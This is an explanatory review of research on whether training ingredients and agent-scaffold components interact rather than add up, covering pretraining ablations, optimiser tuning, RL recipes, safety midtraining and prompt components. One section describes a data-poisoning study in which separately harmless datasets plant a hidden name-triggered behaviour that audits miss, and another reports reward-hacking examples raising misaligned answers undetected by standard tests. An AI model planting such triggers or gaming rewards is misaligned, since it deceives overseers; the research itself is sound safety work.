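In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used ablations of this kind to choose filters for an open collection of three trillion tokens. For each decision, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on data with the change and an identical model on data without it. They stopped the runs after at most 150 billion tokens, because training to completion for every decision would have cost too much. Two sets of rules for removing low-quality web text worked better together than either did alone, and results improved further when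 the researchers also filtered out toxic content and repeated paragraphs. The filters overlapped very little in what they removed, which may be why they kept helping when combined. These results show that each step added something, but not that it added as much as it would have alone.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To check whether gains add up, researchers need a common unit. They can use the loss, which is the model's average prediction error, or the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much compute a change saves. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C and the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

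If two changes work independently, their gains should multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a log scale. If the combined gain differs from the product of their separate gains, the changes interact.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in measuring loss can become a large error in a gain expressed in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

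### Old parts in a modern transformer

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms produced a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only 3.6 million parameters and compared modern and older versions of one feature at a time. For each version, they tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, about the loss from guessing at random among 200 equally likely tokens.

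| Feature | Older version | Modern version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each MLP) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) | LayerNorm, after each block | RMSNorm, before each block | about 2 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |

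These gains multiply to a predicted combined gain of 3.55. When the researchers reverted all four features together, the modern version's gain over the old one was only 1.33, which is less than a quarter of the predicted gain on a log scale.

They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The total predicted from the individual gains was 21.7, and the measured total was 7.9. This adds little independent evidence, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four features. Dividing out their gains leaves a gain of about 6 from the LSTM to the old transformer, in both the prediction and the measurement.

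Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by comparing transformers to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the surrounding parts don't match it. Similarly, an old component could hurt performance more in a modern transformer than it did alongside other old components. The modern features would then be complements, and removing them one at a time would overstate how much each contributes.

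Researchers could test this explanation by adding modern features one at a time to the old transformer. If only pairs of features interact, the product of the add-one gains should fall short of the joint gain, on a log scale, by as much as the product of the remove-one gains exceeds it. The add-one gains should therefore multiply to 1.33² / 3.55, or about 0.5, which means the modern features would on balance make the old transformer worse when added singly. That is possible, but surprising enough to raise doubts about the size of the gap.

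A footnote in the paper adds to these doubts. The researchers got the 1.33 from curves they fitted across models of many sizes. When they read the gain from individual training runs instead, they got 2.7 for the four features and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. These figures make the gap between prediction and measurement much smaller for the four features and somewhat larger for the step from the LSTM.

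The 2.7 is arguably the fairer comparison with 3.55, because the researchers did not fit curves across sizes for the four features separately. The 1.33 also depends on extending the curves beyond the data, because the researchers fitted them only to results from 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations upward, and a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at around 10¹⁵. Multiplying the separate gains overstated the joint gain either way, by a factor of about 1.3 if the joint gain was 2.7, or about 2.7 if it was 1.33.

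### Five changes in combination

Sengupta started from a small transformer that already had rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm before each block, and tested five further changes in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. The models used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. The table gives the average effect of each change on the loss, so negative numbers are improvements.

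| Change | What it does | Average change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Replaces most MLPs with sets of small ones and uses only a few for each token | −0.0983 |
| Muon | Updates most of the weights by a different rule from the standard AdamW | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | Replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size memory | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | Also rescales the output of each block | −0.0194 |
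| Attention gate | Scales the output of each attention layer | +0.0018 |

The four improvements were almost the same with both seeds, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. The experts roughly tripled the model's total parameters, so part of their gain may come from extra capacity. Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine, which is fair for the experts because their average effect is eight times the largest interaction in the study.

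Interactions matter more for the smaller changes. Six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than Sengupta's allowance for chance, and the three largest with the first seed had the same sign with the second. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it, so their benefits partly overlap. Extra normalisation lowered the loss by about 0.008 without the experts and by 0.031 with them. A team that tested extra normalisation only without the experts would have measured about a quarter of the benefit it gives with them.

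These figures depend on the assumption that interactions among three or more changes are small, because the 16 combinations cannot separate them from the pairwise ones. The gate result is a reason to doubt that assumption. Based on the average and pairwise effects, adding the gate alone to the plain model should have raised the loss by about 0.001, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. That comparison used only one seed, but the discrepancy is well outside the usual variation between runs. The pairwise figures imply that the gate helps without Muon and hurts with it, but they are poor evidence that Muon is the cause because they fail to predict what the gate does alone.

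This study and the one by Gundlach and colleagues do not contradict each other, because putting old parts into a modern model can create mismatches that do not arise when researchers add new parts to a model that already works well.

### Where else gains overlap

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 modified transformers with a common baseline, testing some modifications both alone and in pairs. QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and Selective Attention lets the model give less weight to distracting tokens. The table shows how much each raised average accuracy on 12 tests.

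| Model size (parameters) | QK-Norm | Selective Attention | Both | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 billion | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

The sums use unrounded gains. At both sizes, the two changes together did no better than QK-Norm alone. The baseline's accuracy varied between seeds by about 0.2 points, and the researchers trained most of the modified models only once, so the result at 1.2 billion parameters could be partly chance. The same pattern at 3 billion makes it more likely that the gains really do overlap.

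Whether the gains from two components add up can also depend on the architecture around them. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to Muon on a standard transformer with 350 million parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.60 to 16.52 with one refinement, to 16.57 with the other, and to 16.51 with both. If the gains had been additive, it would have fallen to 16.49. The gains added up fairly well in this model, but not in one built on Gated DeltaNet.

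Some interactions fade as training continues. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), the better optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) depended on the architecture after 5 billion training tokens, with differences of 0.022 and 0.017 nats. After 30 billion tokens, the differences were at most 0.002 nats. Sengupta's models trained on only 300 million tokens, so some of their interactions might also have faded in longer runs.

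A public contest provides a rougher comparison across many more recipes. OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge asked entrants to train the best language model they could in under ten minutes, with code and weights that together fit in 16 megabytes. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique. Across all 1,430 usable entries, many techniques seemed to help a lot. Among the 429 strongest, almost all these advantages shrank to near zero or became slightly negative. One exception was blending in predictions from a table of short text sequences, which kept an advantage of 0.080 bits per byte, down from 0.180.

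This fits the idea that a technique helps a weak recipe more than a strong one, but it is only weak evidence that the techniques interact. Entrants changed several things at once, and techniques invented late in the contest appeared mostly in entries that were already good. Selecting entries by score also shrinks the differences between them, whether or not the techniques interact.

### Retuning after a change

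A new component can also interact with the training settings. Suppose a team has tuned its settings for an old method, and the new method works best with different ones. The losses might look like this:

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.30 | 3.34 |
| New method | 3.32 | 3.25 |

Switching to the new method alone raises the loss by 0.02, and switching to the new settings alone raises it by 0.04, but switching to both lowers it by 0.05. A team that tested one change at a time would reject both, even though the new method is better when each method has its best settings.

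Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared the optimiser AdamW with ten alternatives, including several whose inventors had claimed they doubled training speed. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. When they tuned every optimiser separately, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the claimed advantage had come from comparing a tuned new optimiser with a poorly tuned baseline.

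Using the same settings for every optimiser would have made the comparison unfair. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In one test with a 520-million-parameter model, doubling the Soap optimiser's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over a rival. The order of two optimisers could also reverse late in training as the learning rate fell, so an early comparison could pick the wrong one.

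Wen and colleagues tuned one setting at a time. They held the others at their best known values, tried a range of values, and kept a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. This is much better than a single pass, because it retests each setting after the others have changed, but it can still miss a better combination. If the rows of the table above were two values of another setting, the search would start at 3.30 and never reach 3.25, because both cells next to 3.30 are worse.

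The choice of training data can interact with the learning rate too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset did better at one learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single update at learning rate η:

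change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + ½η² × curvature

Alignment measures how well the update from a dataset points toward lower loss on the test text, and curvature measures how quickly that benefit runs out as the step gets longer. At a tiny η, which dataset is better depends on alignment. As η grows, curvature matters more and can reverse the order.

The researchers therefore suggest comparing datasets by training small models at a learning rate far below the usual one. The resulting ranking of 23 datasets nearly matched the ranking from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Small models perform poorly at such low rates, but the method only requires the datasets to come out in the right order.

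Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every model because, they argued, tuning each one separately would introduce another difference between them. This is a sensible way to test whether a team can drop a change into its existing recipe, but it cannot show whether the change would be worth adopting with a recipe designed for it.

Sengupta chose one learning rate for AdamW and another for Muon, and used them for every architecture. Some of the interaction between Muon and the hybrid could therefore come from learning rates that suited the ordinary attention layers better. Retuning the learning rate for each combination of optimizer and architecture would show how much of the interaction remains.

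### From small models to large ones

Many of these experiments used small models because full-size runs are too expensive to repeat, but a gain measured on a small model can shrink on a larger one. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the best optimisers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the decline comes from poor settings. They used a formula to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as their models grew, and Muon, Soap and the related optimiser Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. This is good evidence that poor settings can make a gain seem to shrink with size, but it doesn't prove that they explain the earlier result. Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for size,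 by a different method, and the two groups used different batch sizes. However, at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen's group ran a full search to check the adjusted settings only for AdamW, so the newer optimisers could have been at a disadvantage there.

Other gains grow with size. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the loss of each design to the formula

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. For the old transformer, α was 0.089, close enough to the modern one that the researchers treat the gain from the four newer features as roughly constant.

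They extended these curves to 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations and estimated a total gain of 3,360 from all the advances they considered. This is a very long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860.

Whether a gain grows also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their gain over ordinary transformers of the same period stays at about 2, so there is no progress from year to year. The same models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute.

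Small models are more reliable for finding out whether a change helps than for estimating how much. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven of their promising variants at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline. Two variants that had done badly at 1.2 billion still did badly. But the best of the seven at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion, and the two rankings showed no clear relationship. Most variants differed so little in accuracy that chance could account for much of the reordering.

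Tests on a small model can also miss that a change makes training unstable at a larger scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two variants had gains that were still significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. One of these was HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation to after the MLPs. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

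## Does one fine-tuning ingredient have the same effect in every recipe?

After pretraining, developers use fine-tuning, also called post-training, to teach a model to follow instructions, reason well and refuse dangerous requests. Most of the model's safety behaviour comes from this stage. Developers often mix fine-tuning data from several sources, and it seems natural to check each source before combining them.

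### Data that is harmless until someone mixes it

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed how such checks can fail. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so these "poisoned" examples contained no German. They then trained fresh copies of the model, either on these examples alone or together with clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users.

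| Training data | German answers to prompts that mention Michael |
|---|---|
| Clean lists only | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists only | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |

The model never answered in German when the prompt didn't mention Michael. Neither dataset had an effect alone, so the entire 72-point effect comes from their interaction. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers.

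Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated text. They trained Qwen3-8B on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again with the name Michael in the prompt. Adding modern bird names under other users' names to the training data raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael.

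Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model could link the trait to either. Training favours the link that needs the smallest change to the model, which is probably the link to the task, because the task takes up much more of the prompt than the name does. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversations, which don't include the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

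Clarke and colleagues model this as a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. With the constants they chose for illustration, it predicts about 3% of the full trait from the poisoned lists alone and 76% with the clean lists added. The regression doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, could learn the German trait from poisoned lists alone, given enough of them.

An auditor who read either dataset would see only lists of numbers, and training a test model on each dataset separately would also reveal nothing. Training on the mixture would reveal the problem only if the test prompts included the right name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates, before mixing, but they haven't tested this.

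The experiments show that this can happen, but not that it is common. They used two small language models and data made for the experiments. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data often weakened a poison or made no difference.

They also found the effect with inoculation prompting, a safety technique for developers who must train on examples of bad behaviour. The developers add a prompt that explicitly requests the behaviour, hoping the model won't behave that way without the request. Here the bad behaviour was reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the task properly. Every training set had 970 examples.

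When all 970 training examples were reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were reward hacking and the rest were the model's own clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Cutting the bad examples from 970 to about 194 more than doubled the misalignment rate. Under an ordinary prompt the rate was 4.5%, so a standard safety test would have missed the misalignment. These figures are the highest rates each run reached, so they may overstate the typical level.

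The kind of clean data also mattered. When school maths problems replaced the model's own answers, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with reward hacking alone.

### Adding and removing reinforcement learning ingredients

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) first changed one ingredient at a time in a baseline recipe for this training, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted one choice at a time to its baseline version, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems.

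They summarised each run by fitting a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, M is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B measures how steeply performance rises.

One ingredient was a precision fix that computes the final logits with 32-bit numbers, which reduces small mismatches between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights. Adding it to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference. The loss function, which determines how scores turn into weight updates, followed the same pattern. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO raised the baseline's ceiling substantially, but switching back to DAPO within ScaleRL left the ceiling about the same.

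Substitutes would behave this way. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, no higher than the baseline's with the precision fix alone. Khatri and colleagues say the fix prevents numerical instabilities that affect losses like DAPO, so CISPO may make it less necessary. Dropping both could bring the instability back. The published comparisons don't include a run that drops both, so they can't confirm that CISPO and the precision fix are the ingredients that overlap.

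The size of the interaction is also uncertain. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, far smaller than the 0.09 gain from the fix. But the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so its ceiling is an extrapolation and probably has a wider margin.

Khatri and colleagues kept both ingredients, which seems right. The precision fix helped again when they trained a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. CISPO also learned somewhat faster than DAPO within ScaleRL, with a B of 2.01 against 1.77. If both runs had the same M, at twice that compute CISPO would have made 80% of its total gain and DAPO 77%. CISPO was also less sensitive to one of its settings. A carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar ceiling, so CISPO's advantage depends partly on how well DAPO is tuned.

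### Techniques that suit some models and not others

Papers on reinforcement learning often give conflicting advice, partly because they start from different models and data. To remove some of those differences, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested common techniques in one software framework in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and at each size they compared a base model, which had only been pretrained, with an aligned one that had already received further training.

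Two of the techniques had different effects on the two kinds of model:

| Technique | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Letting one update raise a token's probability further | Little effect, or worse | Better |
| Weighting every token equally in the loss, instead of every answer | Better | Usually worse |

These are interactions with the starting model on any scale, since the effects can change sign.

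The effect of dividing scores by their standard deviation, which many recipes do to keep updates at a steady size, also depended on the data. The division doubles the signal when half the answers in a batch are right (a standard deviation of 0.5) and multiplies it by ten when 99% are right (about 0.1). It made training unstable on easy problems, where the model soon answered almost everything the same way, but made little difference on hard ones.

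Models trained under the same conditions can still need different tuning. The 4-billion-parameter aligned model did best with a limit of 0.32 on upward changes, the highest value tested, while the larger one did best at 0.28. The published configuration also lists a single seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques that had each worked well on base models. As they expected from those separate results, the combination beat DAPO and GRPO, two established recipes, even though DAPO includes more techniques. But beating other complete recipes doesn't show that the gains from the two techniques add up.

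### Random rewards that improve one family of models

The starting model can matter even more than the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with five rewards, some of which contained no useful information. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
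|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family. A researcher who tested only the Qwen model might wrongly conclude that correct answers barely matter.

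Shao and colleagues trace much of this to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B acquired in pretraining. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and these answers were right more often than the others (60.9% against 35.0%). Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. To check that the habit mattered, they made several models begin their answers with a sentence about using Python, without training them.

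| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when starting with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

The same push toward code helped the model that was good at it and hurt the other three. This supports the view that the reward's effect depends on which habits a model already has.

The gain from random rewards also depended on the training method, GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Random rewards favour no answer over any other on average, so they shouldn't teach the model anything by themselves. Shao and colleagues show that the limit biases training toward what the model already tends to do. When they removed it, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation*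 (2025) similarly describes random rewards under such a limit as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including this one, and found that most understated how well the models did before training. Better prompts or answer parsing could therefore have produced some of the reported gain. If the 64.4% reached with the Python sentence were the starting point, the gain from correct answers would fall from 29.1 points to 14.1, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.4. Random rewards would then deliver less than half of the gain from correct answers, instead of nearly three quarters.

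Even if this criticism is right, the effect of the reward still depends on the base model. The starting score cancels out when comparing two rewards on the same model, so correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B whichever baseline is right, and that gap differs between models.

It is less clear whether the Qwen gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test problems that leaked into pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorisation shortcuts in particular layers. One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this account. On competition problems from 2025, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

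### Combining safety-training ingredients

Few published experiments vary two safety-training ingredients together. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It varied both the midtraining and the fine-tuning in three models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters. Midtraining continues pretraining on documents that describe how a model should behave, in the hope that the model will apply those values where later training gives no examples.

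The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. Some midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others described dispatchers who maximised profit. In the fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then replaced 2% of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one in midtraining. They tested the largest model on choices where the motives conflicted.

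| Motive taught in midtraining | Followed it after ambiguous fine-tuning | Followed it with 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The effect of midtraining therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model midtrained on profit followed the charter at most 8% of the time, so charter midtraining gave an advantage of at least 82 percentage points over profit midtraining. With 164 pro-profit examples in the mixture, the advantage could be at most 13 points, because the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, though, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often with those examples as without them, so a safety test consisting only of questions about the models' rules would have missed the difference in behavior.

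Charter midtraining can also add nothing to what fine-tuning already teaches. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and models learned those five fully with or without midtraining. On the other two rules, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the midtraining documents that demonstrated the two rules.

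The effect of midtraining also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a test on a Gemma 4 model, charter midtraining increased charter-following by 34 points after training on example answers, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The control model received less midtraining than the charter model, so these figures are less precise than they look. But both methods used the same kind of controls, so the difference between 34 and 8 is more informative than either figure alone.

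Baines and colleagues describe midtraining as synergistic with fine-tuning that covers every rule. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise describes adding alignment data to pretraining as complementary to later training. "Complementary" may mean only that each stage adds something, not that the interaction is positive.

Other work mostly measures complete recipes or removes one part at a time. *PReMind* (2026) trained a model to respond to visible hazards while using personal facts from its memory. Training for only one of these skills left the model weak at the other. In tests that removed one training component, only one component clearly improved joint success, by 9.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 16.9). Leaving out the replay of past errors gave the lowest rate of critical harm but also the least adequate answers.

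Adding more safety techniques to a recipe may not help much on average. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems proposed 1,601 methods for correcting unwanted behaviour, and their methods became more complex as each run went on. But among methods proposed at the same point in a run, the correlation between complexity and score shrank toward zero. An added technique could still help in some methods and hurt in others, because those effects could cancel out in the average.

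## Does an agent component keep its value when others are added?

Changing an agent's scaffold requires no training, so testing many combinations of components is much cheaper than it is for a training recipe. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common components. Each one was a block of text in the prompt:

| Component | What the text tells the model |
|---|---|
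| Tool use | How to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer |
| Planning | Before each action, work out what is missing and how to find it |
| Memory | Keep track of confirmed facts and open questions |
| Structured reasoning | At each step, write down the evidence, the gaps and the next step |
| Reflection | After each result, judge whether it helped |

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B and limited the agent to four steps per question. With each combination of components, the agent answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from more than one article, and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. The HotpotQA F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

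On HotpotQA, tool use alone beat all five components together, with an average score of 0.233 against 0.177 over ten seeds (p = 0.023). Liu published ten-seed averages for ten larger sets that include tool use. None beat tool use alone, and six did significantly worse, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The maths problems gave a different result. The agent solved 22% with tool use alone and 24% with the full set of components, but 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding memory to those three made little difference (42%), so nearly all of the drop to 24% came when planning was added as well. These figures come from a single run.

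### Two additions that hurt less together

On HotpotQA, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tool use alone. In the first run they did much less harm together than separately. Liu later repeated these combinations with more seeds, and the effect shrank:

| Agent | First run | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
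| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool use and both | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Additive prediction for both | 0.145 | 0.175 |
| Interaction | 0.126 | 0.045 |

In the first run, adding reasoning alone lowered the score by 0.067, and adding reflection alone lowered it by 0.072. If these effects were additive, the agent with both would have scored 0.284 − 0.067 − 0.072 = 0.145. It scored 0.271, which is 0.126 higher.

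Much of that gap was luck. In the first run, tool use alone and tool use with both additions each scored 0.051 above their ten-seed averages, and both scores are added when calculating the interaction. The other two scores were closer to their averages. The interaction calculated from the ten-seed averages is 0.045, about twice its standard error if the errors in the four averages are independent. It could be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first run suggested.

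Liu also reports a three-way interaction of 0.175, meaning reasoning and reflection work better together when the agent has tool use. In the first run, their interaction was 0.126 with tool use and −0.048 without it. Replacing 0.126 with the ten-seed figure would roughly halve the three-way interaction. The original estimate's 95% interval was already wide, from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu presents it as exploratory.

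### What a 92% fit leaves out

Liu then fitted a model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whichever other components are present. It explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can assess components independently.

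Tool use alone explains about 86%, which makes the 91.6% less impressive. Agents with tool use averaged 0.204 and agents without it averaged 0.043, so any model that includes tool use will fit well. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about 5% more.

A developer has to decide which components to add to an agent that already has tools. Among the 16 combinations with tool use, an additive model of the other four components explains only about 37% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions and chance. Chance could account for most of it, since a single combination's score typically varied by about 0.04 from seed to seed, which is about as much as the scores vary across these 16 combinations. The table is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the four components interact. The failure of the pairwise model doesn't resolve this, because a model with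 16 coefficients will easily overfit 32 noisy scores.

The effect of tool use is also hard to interpret, because the tool instructions contained the command for submitting an answer. An agent without them had no proper way to submit one. Liu acknowledges that some of the apparent value of tools comes from being able to submit an answer.

### Shapley values

To give each component a single number, Liu calculated its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the five components in every possible order, of which there are 120, and recording how much the score changes each time planning joins. The average of those changes is planning's Shapley value. As a formula, for component i out of n,

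φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and f is the score. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley values always sum to the difference between the full system and the bare one, which here is 0.210 − 0.047 = 0.163. Remove-one credits sum to 0.204 in the same data and add-one credits to 0.283. The table compares the measures, all from the first HotpotQA run:

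| Component | Added to the bare agent | Added to tool use alone | Remove-one credit in the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

A Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is an average, so like a main effect it hides how a component's contribution depends on which others are present. With only two components, the two measures are identical. In the table, structured reasoning has a positive Shapley value, although adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score. Planning has the lowest Shapley value, but removing it from the full agent would have changed the score very little, and removing memory would have improved it more. On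 the maths problems, planning's Shapley value was −0.057, but adding it to the other four components lowered accuracy by 0.18.

The average also includes agents that nobody would build. Planning is added before tool use in half of the 120 orders, so half of the weight in planning's Shapley value comes from agents that had no command for submitting an answer.

Liu says that tool use accounts for 70% of the scaffold's value, but this figure counts all five components' values as positive. Planning and memory have negative values, so the value of tool use, 0.177, is larger than the scaffold's total gain of 0.163.

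### Adding the best component first

Few teams can test every combination, so many build a scaffold greedily. They keep adding whichever component helps most and stop when no addition helps. Liu warns against this and says that on the maths problems it would stop at tool use alone, with 22% solved, because adding any one other component makes the agent worse.

The paper's own results contradict this. Adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result reported. Greedy selection would have found this set, as well as the best set on HotpotQA with both the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

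Greedy removal does slightly worse. Starting from the full set on HotpotQA with the smaller model, it would drop memory, then planning, then stop at 0.271, because dropping either reasoning or reflection alone lowers the score. Dropping both raises it to 0.284, but that difference is small and was well within chance over ten seeds.

Liu argues more generally that greedy selection is safer if a component's gain never grows as others are added, and that the gain grew in 183 of 325 comparisons (56%). But that share isn't distinguishable from half, which is roughly what chance would produce if the effects were additive. The most striking reversal is also doubtful. Structured reasoning hurt an agent that had only tools and raised the score of one with tools, planning and reflection from 0.160 to 0.254. But over ten seeds, the agent that had scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170.

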